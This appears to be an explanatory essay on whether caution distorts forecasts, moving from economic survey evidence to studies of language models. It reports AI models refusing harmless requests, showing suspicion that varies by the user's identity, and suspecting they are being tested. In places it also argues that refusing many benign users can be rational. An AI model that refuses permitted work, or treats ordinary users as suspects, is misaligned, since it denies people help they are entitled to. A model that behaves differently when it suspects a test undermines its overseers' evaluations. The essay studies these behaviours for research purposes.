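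It is also an assumption that people answer surveys from their worst-case model. *Identifying Ambiguity Shocks in Business Cycle Models Using Survey Data* (Bhandari, Borovička and Ho, 2016) states this assumption openly and shows that survey answers fit the pattern it implies. This is reasonable evidence that worst-case evaluation leaks into people's forecasts, but it is weaker than a direct test because something else could produce the same pattern.

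### What investors expect

Stock returns are a cleaner test because it is much clearer which outcome investors fear. In *Do survey expectations of stock returns reflect risk adjustments?*, Adam, Matveev and Nagel (2021) tested two ways caution could affect investors' forecasts.

The first is the economist John Cochrane's suggestion that people might report the probabilities they trade on. Suppose a stock will either gain 30% or lose 10%, with equal probability, so its expected return is 10%. A safe bond pays 2%. An investor who is content to hold some of each values an extra dollar more after a loss than after a gain. The investor therefore trades as if the gain had a probability of only 30%, which gives the stock an expected return of 2%, the same as the bond. An investor who used these probabilities to answer a survey would forecast a return of 2%. The same reasoning applies to anyone who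 can trade both the stock and the bond freely, even if their beliefs about the stock are wrong, so Cochrane's suggestion implies that survey forecasts should equal the safe interest rate.

Adam and colleagues looked at surveys of individual investors, company finance chiefs, professional investors and economists. Respondents expected stock returns to exceed the yield on US Treasury debt by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the survey and the period. Wealthy investors' answers were similar to those of other investors, so the gap probably doesn't come from people who wanted to borrow but couldn't.

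A milder tilt could lower the forecasts without taking them all the way down to the safe rate. Adam and colleagues compared the forecasts with actual returns and with statistical predictions based on the ratio of share prices to dividends. On average, the forecasts were roughly unbiased. Using the statistical predictions, they could rule out pessimism on average for 11 of the 28 series and optimism on average for only one. But the errors varied predictably over time. Investors were too optimistic in the late-1990s boom and too pessimistic in early 2009, after the crash. Overall, they were optimistic roughly as often as they were pessimistic.

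These averages can't exclude a small tilt toward pessimism. In one long series of investor forecasts, the estimated error is 2.1 points on the optimistic side, with a margin of almost 4 points either way. One point of pessimism, about the size of households' inflation error, is within that margin. Optimism from another source, such as a belief that recent gains will continue, could also hide a tilt. The evidence is much stronger against a tilt large enough to explain why stocks earn so much more than bonds, because such a tilt would lower forecasts to about the safe rate. Investors who demand a higher return for taking risks apparently don't subtract that extra return from their forecasts.

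Adam and colleagues also checked professional economists' forecasts from 1968 to 2019. For the current quarter, the economists underpredicted output growth by about 0.1 percentage points and overpredicted unemployment by 0.03. For four quarters ahead, both errors had the opposite sign, and neither was clearly different from zero. Fear of bad outcomes should matter more when the future is less certain, so it can't easily explain a slight pessimism that disappears at longer horizons.

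### Measuring caution and forecasts in the same people

Neither group of researchers measured how cautious each person was. O'Doherty (2025) did, in a doctoral thesis titled *Essays in Consumer Heterogeneity and Expectations*, by matching surveys that 1,651 Americans had taken. One survey, in 2012, used a version of Ellsberg's urn problem to find the known chance of winning that each person considered as good as a bet with unknown odds. Someone who considered a known 40% chance as good as the unknown bet has an ambiguity aversion of 10 points, because 40% is 10 points below 50%. The other surveys, from 2008 to 2012, asked for inflation forecasts.

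About 53% of those who took the urn survey were averse to ambiguity. Among them, O'Doherty finds that people at the 90th percentile of aversion overestimated future inflation by 0.52 percentage points more than people at the 10th, after accounting for income, financial literacy and aversion to ordinary risk. More averse people also made gloomier forecasts of unemployment, food and fuel prices, government debt and, if they owned a home, house prices.

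Even if ambiguity aversion causes these errors, it probably explains only part of them. Removing it would lower the most averse person's inflation forecast by about 0.6 points on one measure of forecasts, where the average overprediction was 1.56, and by about 1.0 on another, where the average was 1.12. The effect would be half as large for someone in the middle of the scale. Questions about a few imaginary urns measure ambiguity aversion only roughly, though, so the true relationship may be stronger.

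O'Doherty suggests that caution affects how people interpret news. Suppose a person who dislikes inflation doesn't know whether to give news about it a weight of 0.2 or 0.6. If they forecast for the worst case, they give bad news the higher weight and good news the lower one. News of a one-point rise then raises their forecast by 0.6, while news of a one-point fall lowers it by only 0.2. If both kinds of news are equally common, the forecast will be 0.2 too high on average. Worst-case evaluation would then leak into the update itself, whereas in Bhandari and colleagues' model it distorts the forecast only after the person has interpreted the evidence.

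To test this, O'Doherty uses professional forecasts as a stand-in for the news people hear. People's expectations responded more to signs of rising inflation than of falling inflation, and the difference was about three times as large for strongly averse people as for mildly averse ones.

The results for income are harder to interpret. Greater ambiguity aversion might explain why poorer households' inflation errors are about twice as large as richer households'. O'Doherty writes in the thesis's abstract that ambiguity preferences vary with income, but in the relevant chapter reports only a small relationship, which fades after accounting for demographic differences such as age and education. The chapter concludes that poorer households have much the same underlying preferences but behave as if they were more averse to ambiguity, possibly because they face more uncertainty.

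### Do the results conflict?

| Source | People | Forecast | Compared with | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and colleagues | US households | Unemployment and inflation | Statistical forecast | 0.52 and 1.22 points too high |
| Adam and colleagues | Investors and finance chiefs | Stock returns | Later returns and statistical forecast | Close to zero |
| Adam and colleagues | Professional forecasters | Output growth and unemployment | Later outcomes | Very small |
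| O’Doherty | US adults averse to ambiguity | Inflation | Later inflation | 1.56 points too high |

The results are compatible because the surveys asked different people different questions. One of the investor surveys, for example, accepted only people with at least $10,000 in stocks, bonds or funds. Households with higher incomes and more education make smaller errors about inflation and unemployment, but Bhandari and colleagues found that even these households were noticeably biased.

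The choice of question doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. Since 2013, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has asked ordinary households how likely stock prices are to be higher a year later. By O'Doherty's calculation, households underestimated that chance by about 42 percentage points on average. Stocks rose in most of those years, so even a sensible forecast would look somewhat pessimistic in hindsight. Still, the result suggests households may be pessimistic about the stock market as well, while the investors in Adam and colleagues' surveys were not.

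Some of the apparent disagreement about inflation comes from what each group of researchers counts as bad news. Adam and colleagues assume that inflation is higher in good times, so they count it as optimistic when professionals overpredict consumer prices, whereas Bhandari and colleagues count the same error by households as pessimistic. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that the right label is uncertain, because an unexpected rise in prices hurts savers but helps people with mortgages.

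The results could also depend on the benchmark, a statistical model that uses data up to 2019, which a household answering in 1985 didn't have. Masolo (2019), in a discussion also titled *Survey data and subjective beliefs in business cycle models*, suggests estimating the model with only the data available at each date, and asks how much the results depend on the Great Recession. Hindsight is probably not the main cause of the errors, though. When Bhandari and colleagues used professional forecasts as the benchmark in 2016, households still overpredicted unemployment by 0.55 points and inflation by 1.01.

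### Other reasons for gloomy forecasts

Households could overpredict inflation because they notice some prices more than others. *Sectoral Price Salience and Price Flexibility* (Mesquita, 2025) finds that household expectations depend on how often a price changes rather than on how much people spend on the product. Someone who has just seen fuel prices jump may expect high inflation without being cautious.

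That doesn't explain why the same households also overpredict unemployment, but a mistaken view of the economy might. Hou and Wang (2020), in *Uncovering Subjective Models from Survey Expectations*, find that people expect unemployment to rise when they expect higher inflation and hear news about it. Professional forecasts and the actual data don't show this pattern. A household that notices price rises could therefore forecast higher inflation and, because it believes inflation destroys jobs, higher unemployment too. The two errors would move together, as they do in the Michigan survey, even if the household didn't tilt its forecasts towards bad outcomes.

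Slow learning is another possible cause. Bhandari and colleagues reject it as a full explanation because slow learners should be too optimistic in a recession, before they have absorbed the bad news, whereas households become more pessimistic. They also argue that slow learners should be right on average. But O'Doherty points out that slow learners can keep overpredicting inflation while it trends downwards, and inflation was much lower at the end of the period Bhandari and colleagues studied than at the start. Slow learning could therefore explain some of the average inflation error, even if it can't explain why households become more pessimistic in recessions.

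House price forecasts provide some evidence for pessimism rather than these alternatives. Homeowners in the New York survey underpredicted house price growth by about 2 to 3 points, whereas people who only noticed price rises too much should have overpredicted it. But O'Doherty also finds that richer homeowners made larger errors on house prices, the reverse of the usual pattern, and the survey covers years when house prices rose strongly.

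Comparing people with similar information but different stakes would be more informative. Inflation reduces the value of savings and the burden of debt, so a worst-case forecaster with savings should predict more of it than one with a mortgage. O'Doherty cites research by Masolo and Monti in which savers did expect higher inflation than borrowers. This nearly meets the definition of a leak, but savers and borrowers also differ in other ways and may follow different news. Masolo cites British research by Michelacci and Paciello that accounts for households' wealth and still finds that uncertainty about the right model affects their expectations.

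### The same test on an artificial agent

These surveys can't show how often worst-case evaluation leaks into artificial agents' predictions, because that depends on how designers build the agents, as the contrast between MOPO and RAMBO shows. The investor surveys suggest that an agent can demand compensation for risk without lowering its forecasts. The household surveys are a reason not to assume that every pessimistic forecast comes from caution. An artificial agent could also be too pessimistic because of poor data or a wrong model.

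With an artificial agent, however, a designer can run the comparison between savers and borrowers properly. The designer could give two copies of the agent the same records about a person. One would have to decide whether to share a task with that person, and the other would hold an insurance policy that pays out if the person is hostile. The designer would ask both for the probability of hostility. If caution affects only their choices, they should give the same answer, but if it also tilts the probabilities they report, the first copy's answer will be much higher. Poor data or a wrong model would affect both copies equally, so neither could produce this difference.

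The designer can also choose how often the simulated person is hostile, which avoids arguments about the benchmark. The test would be worth repeating after runs of good results and runs of bad ones, because an agent's errors could cancel out on average. Investors' forecasts looked unbiased on average partly because their optimism in booms offset their pessimism after crashes.

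## Language models that treat harmless users as hostile

Among AI systems that the public already uses, large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are the closest to maxmin agents, because their developers train them on many hostile requests and penalize them heavily for helping with harm. They don't compute a maxmin rule, since they have no explicit set of possible users to search for the worst one. But they sometimes refuse harmless requests, and the users they refuse may feel accused.

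Language models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound harmful, which researchers call over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Training a model to refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse more of these harmless ones.

### Two explanations for a wrongful refusal

The model may think that the user means harm, or it may think that harm is unlikely but too costly to risk.

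Suppose helping a harmless user gains 1, helping a hostile user loses 50, and refusing is worth 0. If $p$ is the probability that the user is hostile, helping is worth

$$(1-p)-50p=1-51p$$

so refusing is better whenever $p$ is above 1/51, or about 2%. Take 100 users who each have a 3% chance of being hostile. Refusing them all gives up 97 units of benefit on average and avoids a loss of 150. The policy makes sense even though about 97 of the 100 mean no harm. An honest explanation would be that the answer could do serious damage in the wrong hands, not that this user seems dangerous.

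This calculation uses a single probability and ordinary expected utility. Worst-case evaluation would make the model refuse even more often. With a best estimate of 1%, helping is worth 0.49, but a maxmin agent that considered probabilities up to 5% plausible would value helping at −1.55 and refuse.

A refusal alone doesn't reveal how likely the model thought it was that the user was hostile, just as with the agent that declined to share a task. Training may not determine that estimate either. If developers reward only the model's decisions, a model that estimates 3% and refuses above 2% earns the same reward as one that estimates 60% and refuses above 50%. The heavy penalty could affect only the decision, or it could also raise the estimate, which would be a leak.

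A forecast can be too high for reasons other than the penalty. Suppose half of the training requests on some topic were hostile, but only 1% of real ones are. A user then phrases a request in a way that is three times as common among harmless users as among hostile ones. This should lower the estimated chance that the request is hostile from 1% to about 0.3%, but a model that had learned the training proportion would lower it from 50% to 25%. That model would overestimate hostility because of its training data.

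Some refusal policies openly weigh the harms and benefits of answering. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) bases the decision on factors such as how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. A company could refuse a request on these grounds without judging the person who sent it.

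### How often models refuse harmless requests

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) traces the tests for this behaviour from XSTest, with 250 handwritten safe requests, to OR-Bench, with 80,000 requests. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026 and found refusal rates of 0.4% to 2.8% on XSTest, but 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer collection.

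Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how often several models refused appropriate requests that touched on sensitive subjects. Anthropic tested each model without instructions and then with the standing instructions it uses on its consumer site, claude.ai.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, no instructions | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai instructions |
|---|---|---|
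| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The instructions also raised the share of harmful requests that Fable 5.1 handled safely, from 94.67% to 99.53%. They may have made the model more cautious without changing its estimate of harm, or they may have raised that estimate. The refusal rates fit both explanations.

Neither set of figures gives the rate in everyday use, because the test writers pick requests that touch on harmful subjects or sound harmful. The choice of requests probably explains much of the gap between Anthropic's results and those on FalseReject.

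Anthropic ran these tests without its production classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations and can block an answer. Anthropic says it gave Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers "a wider safety margin" and expects them to block some benign uses. On the hard part of OR-Bench, Jordan found that a classifier blocked Claude Opus 5 on 17.4% of requests and the model itself refused 6.2%, so the classifier caused roughly three-quarters of the failures to answer. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the safeguards on an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, sent about 8% of the tasks in one set of benchmarks to a weaker model. Most of the tasks sent were science questions.

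A classifier separate from the language model makes this kind of block, so the model's assessment of the user wouldn't explain it. Like the diamond alarm, the classifier can respond to a small chance of harm without changing the model's own estimate of that chance.

### What the pattern of refusals suggests

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, many of them several years old, and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it helped with harmful ones. If the models differed only in how much risk they accepted, those that refused more harmless requests should have helped with fewer harmful ones.

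| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen did better than Airavata on both measures, which a difference in caution can't explain. Qwen must be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Llama and DeepSeek look more like a cautious model and a permissive one. The same trade-off can appear between versions of a single model. In its report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that on cybersecurity tests the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

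Particular words seem to trigger some refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) studied 2,390 conversations from an authorized competition in defending computer systems, where every request was legitimate. Models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. The difference remained when users explained that they were defenders or had permission. In a clearer example from Al Hasan and Biswas, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a message from someone who was proud to be Jewish, though the message posed no obvious risk of harm.

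*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that presenting a request as from a legal authority made small models refuse more often. A claim of authority should raise a model's estimate of bad intent only if hostile users make such claims more often than honest users do. This may be true in the training data, where many hostile users presumably lie about who they are, but is unlikely in a courthouse.

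The problem is larger in models that take speech as input. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), Gemini-2.5 refused an average of 66.2% of harmless queries that sounded harmful. Every model refused less often when it also received a written description of the background. The description added evidence but did not change how bad a mistake would be, so at least some of these refusals came from misreading the situation.

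### What happens inside a model that refuses

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for evidence of the two explanations inside versions of Qwen2, Llama2 and Llama3. They recorded the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes at each position in a text. They took one reading at the end of the user's request and another at the end of the full prompt, after the formatting marks that follow the request.

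They located two clusters of hidden states, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused were closer to the harmless, answered cluster at the end of the request, but closer to the harmful, refused cluster at the end of the prompt. The model apparently represented these requests as harmless but refused them anyway.

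To test this further, Zhao and colleagues altered the hidden states directly. They added a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the hidden states of a harmless request towards the harmful cluster changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them in the direction associated with refusal generally left the answer at "No", although the same push made the model refuse when given the request alone. In Llama2 the two directions were nearly unrelated, with a similarity of about 0.1 on a scale where 1 means identical.

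A reader of the authors' online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, pointed out that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to help. The authors replied that the refusal direction may just make the model produce the words it uses to refuse. If so, the model may wrongly refuse some requests out of verbal habit, without weighing the consequences.

These results count against the idea that the model usually thinks a wrongly refused request is harmful. But they don't establish that it refuses because it gives a small chance of harm a lot of weight, since closeness to a cluster doesn't measure the probability of harm. A request with a 3% chance of causing harm and one with no chance would presumably both sit among the harmless requests. The experiment also measured the harmfulness of the request, not the sender's intentions.

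*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the language model OLMo relies on a single signal of harm when refusing requests, but uses more of the information it holds when making explicit moral judgments. Such a model could refuse a request that it would judge acceptable if someone asked.

### Asking the model about the user

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring suspicion separately from refusal. They showed a model a conversation, then asked it multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether the user's intent was good-faith or abusive. They recorded the probability the model gave each answer and averaged over several wordings and orders. From these answers they learned a compact summary of how the model represents its users.

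The three models Holmov and colleagues tested don't seem to treat users as hostile by default. When the researchers averaged the summaries over many conversations, the typical user came out as benign with a confidence of 0.98. That figure measures how clearly the summary falls on the benign side, not the share of users the models estimate to be benign.

In Llama-3.1-8B, inferred intent predicted refusal. Given a request the model refused and one it answered, the measure ranked the refused one as more hostile 94% of the time. Inferred intent also affected refusal directly. When the researchers changed how the model represented the user but kept the request the same, the model refused less often, though it still refused most of the time.

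Both explanations predict this, because a model that refuses when its estimate is above 2% should respond to a change in that estimate just as a model that refuses above 50% does. Holmov and colleagues also used harmful requests, for which refusal is usually right, so their results don't show how a model represents a harmless user it refuses. Their measure may not isolate intent, since the models represented hostile, skeptical and unforgiving users in almost the same way.

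*User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues) scored refusal and suspicion separately on borderline requests from OR-Bench. A response counted as suspicious if it questioned the user's motive or demanded a justification. Claude Sonnet 5 received the same requests from 280 different identities. It refused well-known people in AI about as often as ordinary users, but its suspicion varied from person to person. It responded with suspicion 7.3 percentage points less often to Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, than to an average member of the public. It did so 14 points more often to Emily Bender, and gave her substantive help 13 points less often.

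An average refusal rate can hide large differences in how a model treats people. But a model that sounds suspicious doesn't necessarily expect harm. It might ask for a justification because asking takes little effort and occasionally prevents something serious.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

No published study seems to have asked models how likely a harmless user is to mean harm and compared the answers with their refusals, while varying only the penalty for mistakes. Researchers could do this by training several copies of one model on the same requests, with the same information about which users were hostile, and changing only the penalty for helping a hostile user.

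They would then give each copy a new set of requests, 1% of them from hostile users. They would ask for help in one conversation and, in a separate one, ask how likely the user was to mean harm. The conversations need to be separate because a model that has just refused may raise its estimate to justify the refusal. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a typical harmless request, when helping gains 1. The estimates in the last three columns are illustrative.

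| Penalty | Refusing is better above | Cost affects only the decision | Cost leaks into the forecast | Forecast wrong for other reasons | Refusal is a habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | Says 1%, helps | Says 2%, helps | Says 40%, refuses | Says 1%, refuses |
| 50 | 2% | Says 1%, helps | Says 10%, refuses | Says 40%, refuses | Says 1%, refuses |
| 500 | 0.2% | Says 1%, refuses | Says 50%, refuses | Says 40%, refuses | Says 1%, refuses |

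A real model could show a mixture of these patterns. It could also have learned to give polite answers about users, so researchers should compare its answers with its hidden states, using methods like those of Zhao and Holmov. Researchers could avoid training separate copies by describing the penalty in the prompt. But a model might treat a warning about severe penalties as evidence that hostile users are common, and raise its estimate for that reason.

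### Suspecting a test

A model may also suspect that its user is a researcher running a test. In the main experiments by Zhong and colleagues, a judge found that the models' reasoning mentioned a possible test in 213 of 14,066 trials, or 1.5%. Every trial was a test, so these suspicions were correct, and measuring false suspicion requires conversations with real users.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute collected records of its own staff using Claude Code, a programming assistant, to compare with its tests. The paper distinguishes between a model mentioning unprompted that it suspects a test and its ability to recognize one when asked. Some suspicion may be unavoidable, because many of the dangers the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do in practice. A model given a real task of this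 kind could reasonably, but wrongly, take it for a test.

Models don't always mention their suspicions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to translate a model's internal states into ordinary language. The translations mentioned a test more often when the model was reading test transcripts than real conversations, and making the tests more realistic reduced the difference. The suspicion therefore seems to follow the evidence to some extent. But nobody can check directly what the model believes, and the translations sometimes contain false details.

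None of this work establishes how often models wrongly suspect a test in ordinary use. Even a low rate could matter, because real conversations far outnumber tests. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is a test, and a model suspects half of the tests but only 1% of the real conversations. About 95% of its suspicions would then be false. A model that mistook a real request for a test might take the consequences of its actions less seriously, or behave more cautiously than the user needs.

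A model's statements about tests may not be stable forecasts. OpenAI notes that models may use "evaluation" and "training" interchangeably, or alternate between saying they are in one and saying they are in the other. Asking for a probability several times, in different words, would be better. A high average could mean that tests were common in training, or that failing to notice one was heavily penalized. Researchers could find out which by training copies of the model with the same share of tests but different penalties for missing them.
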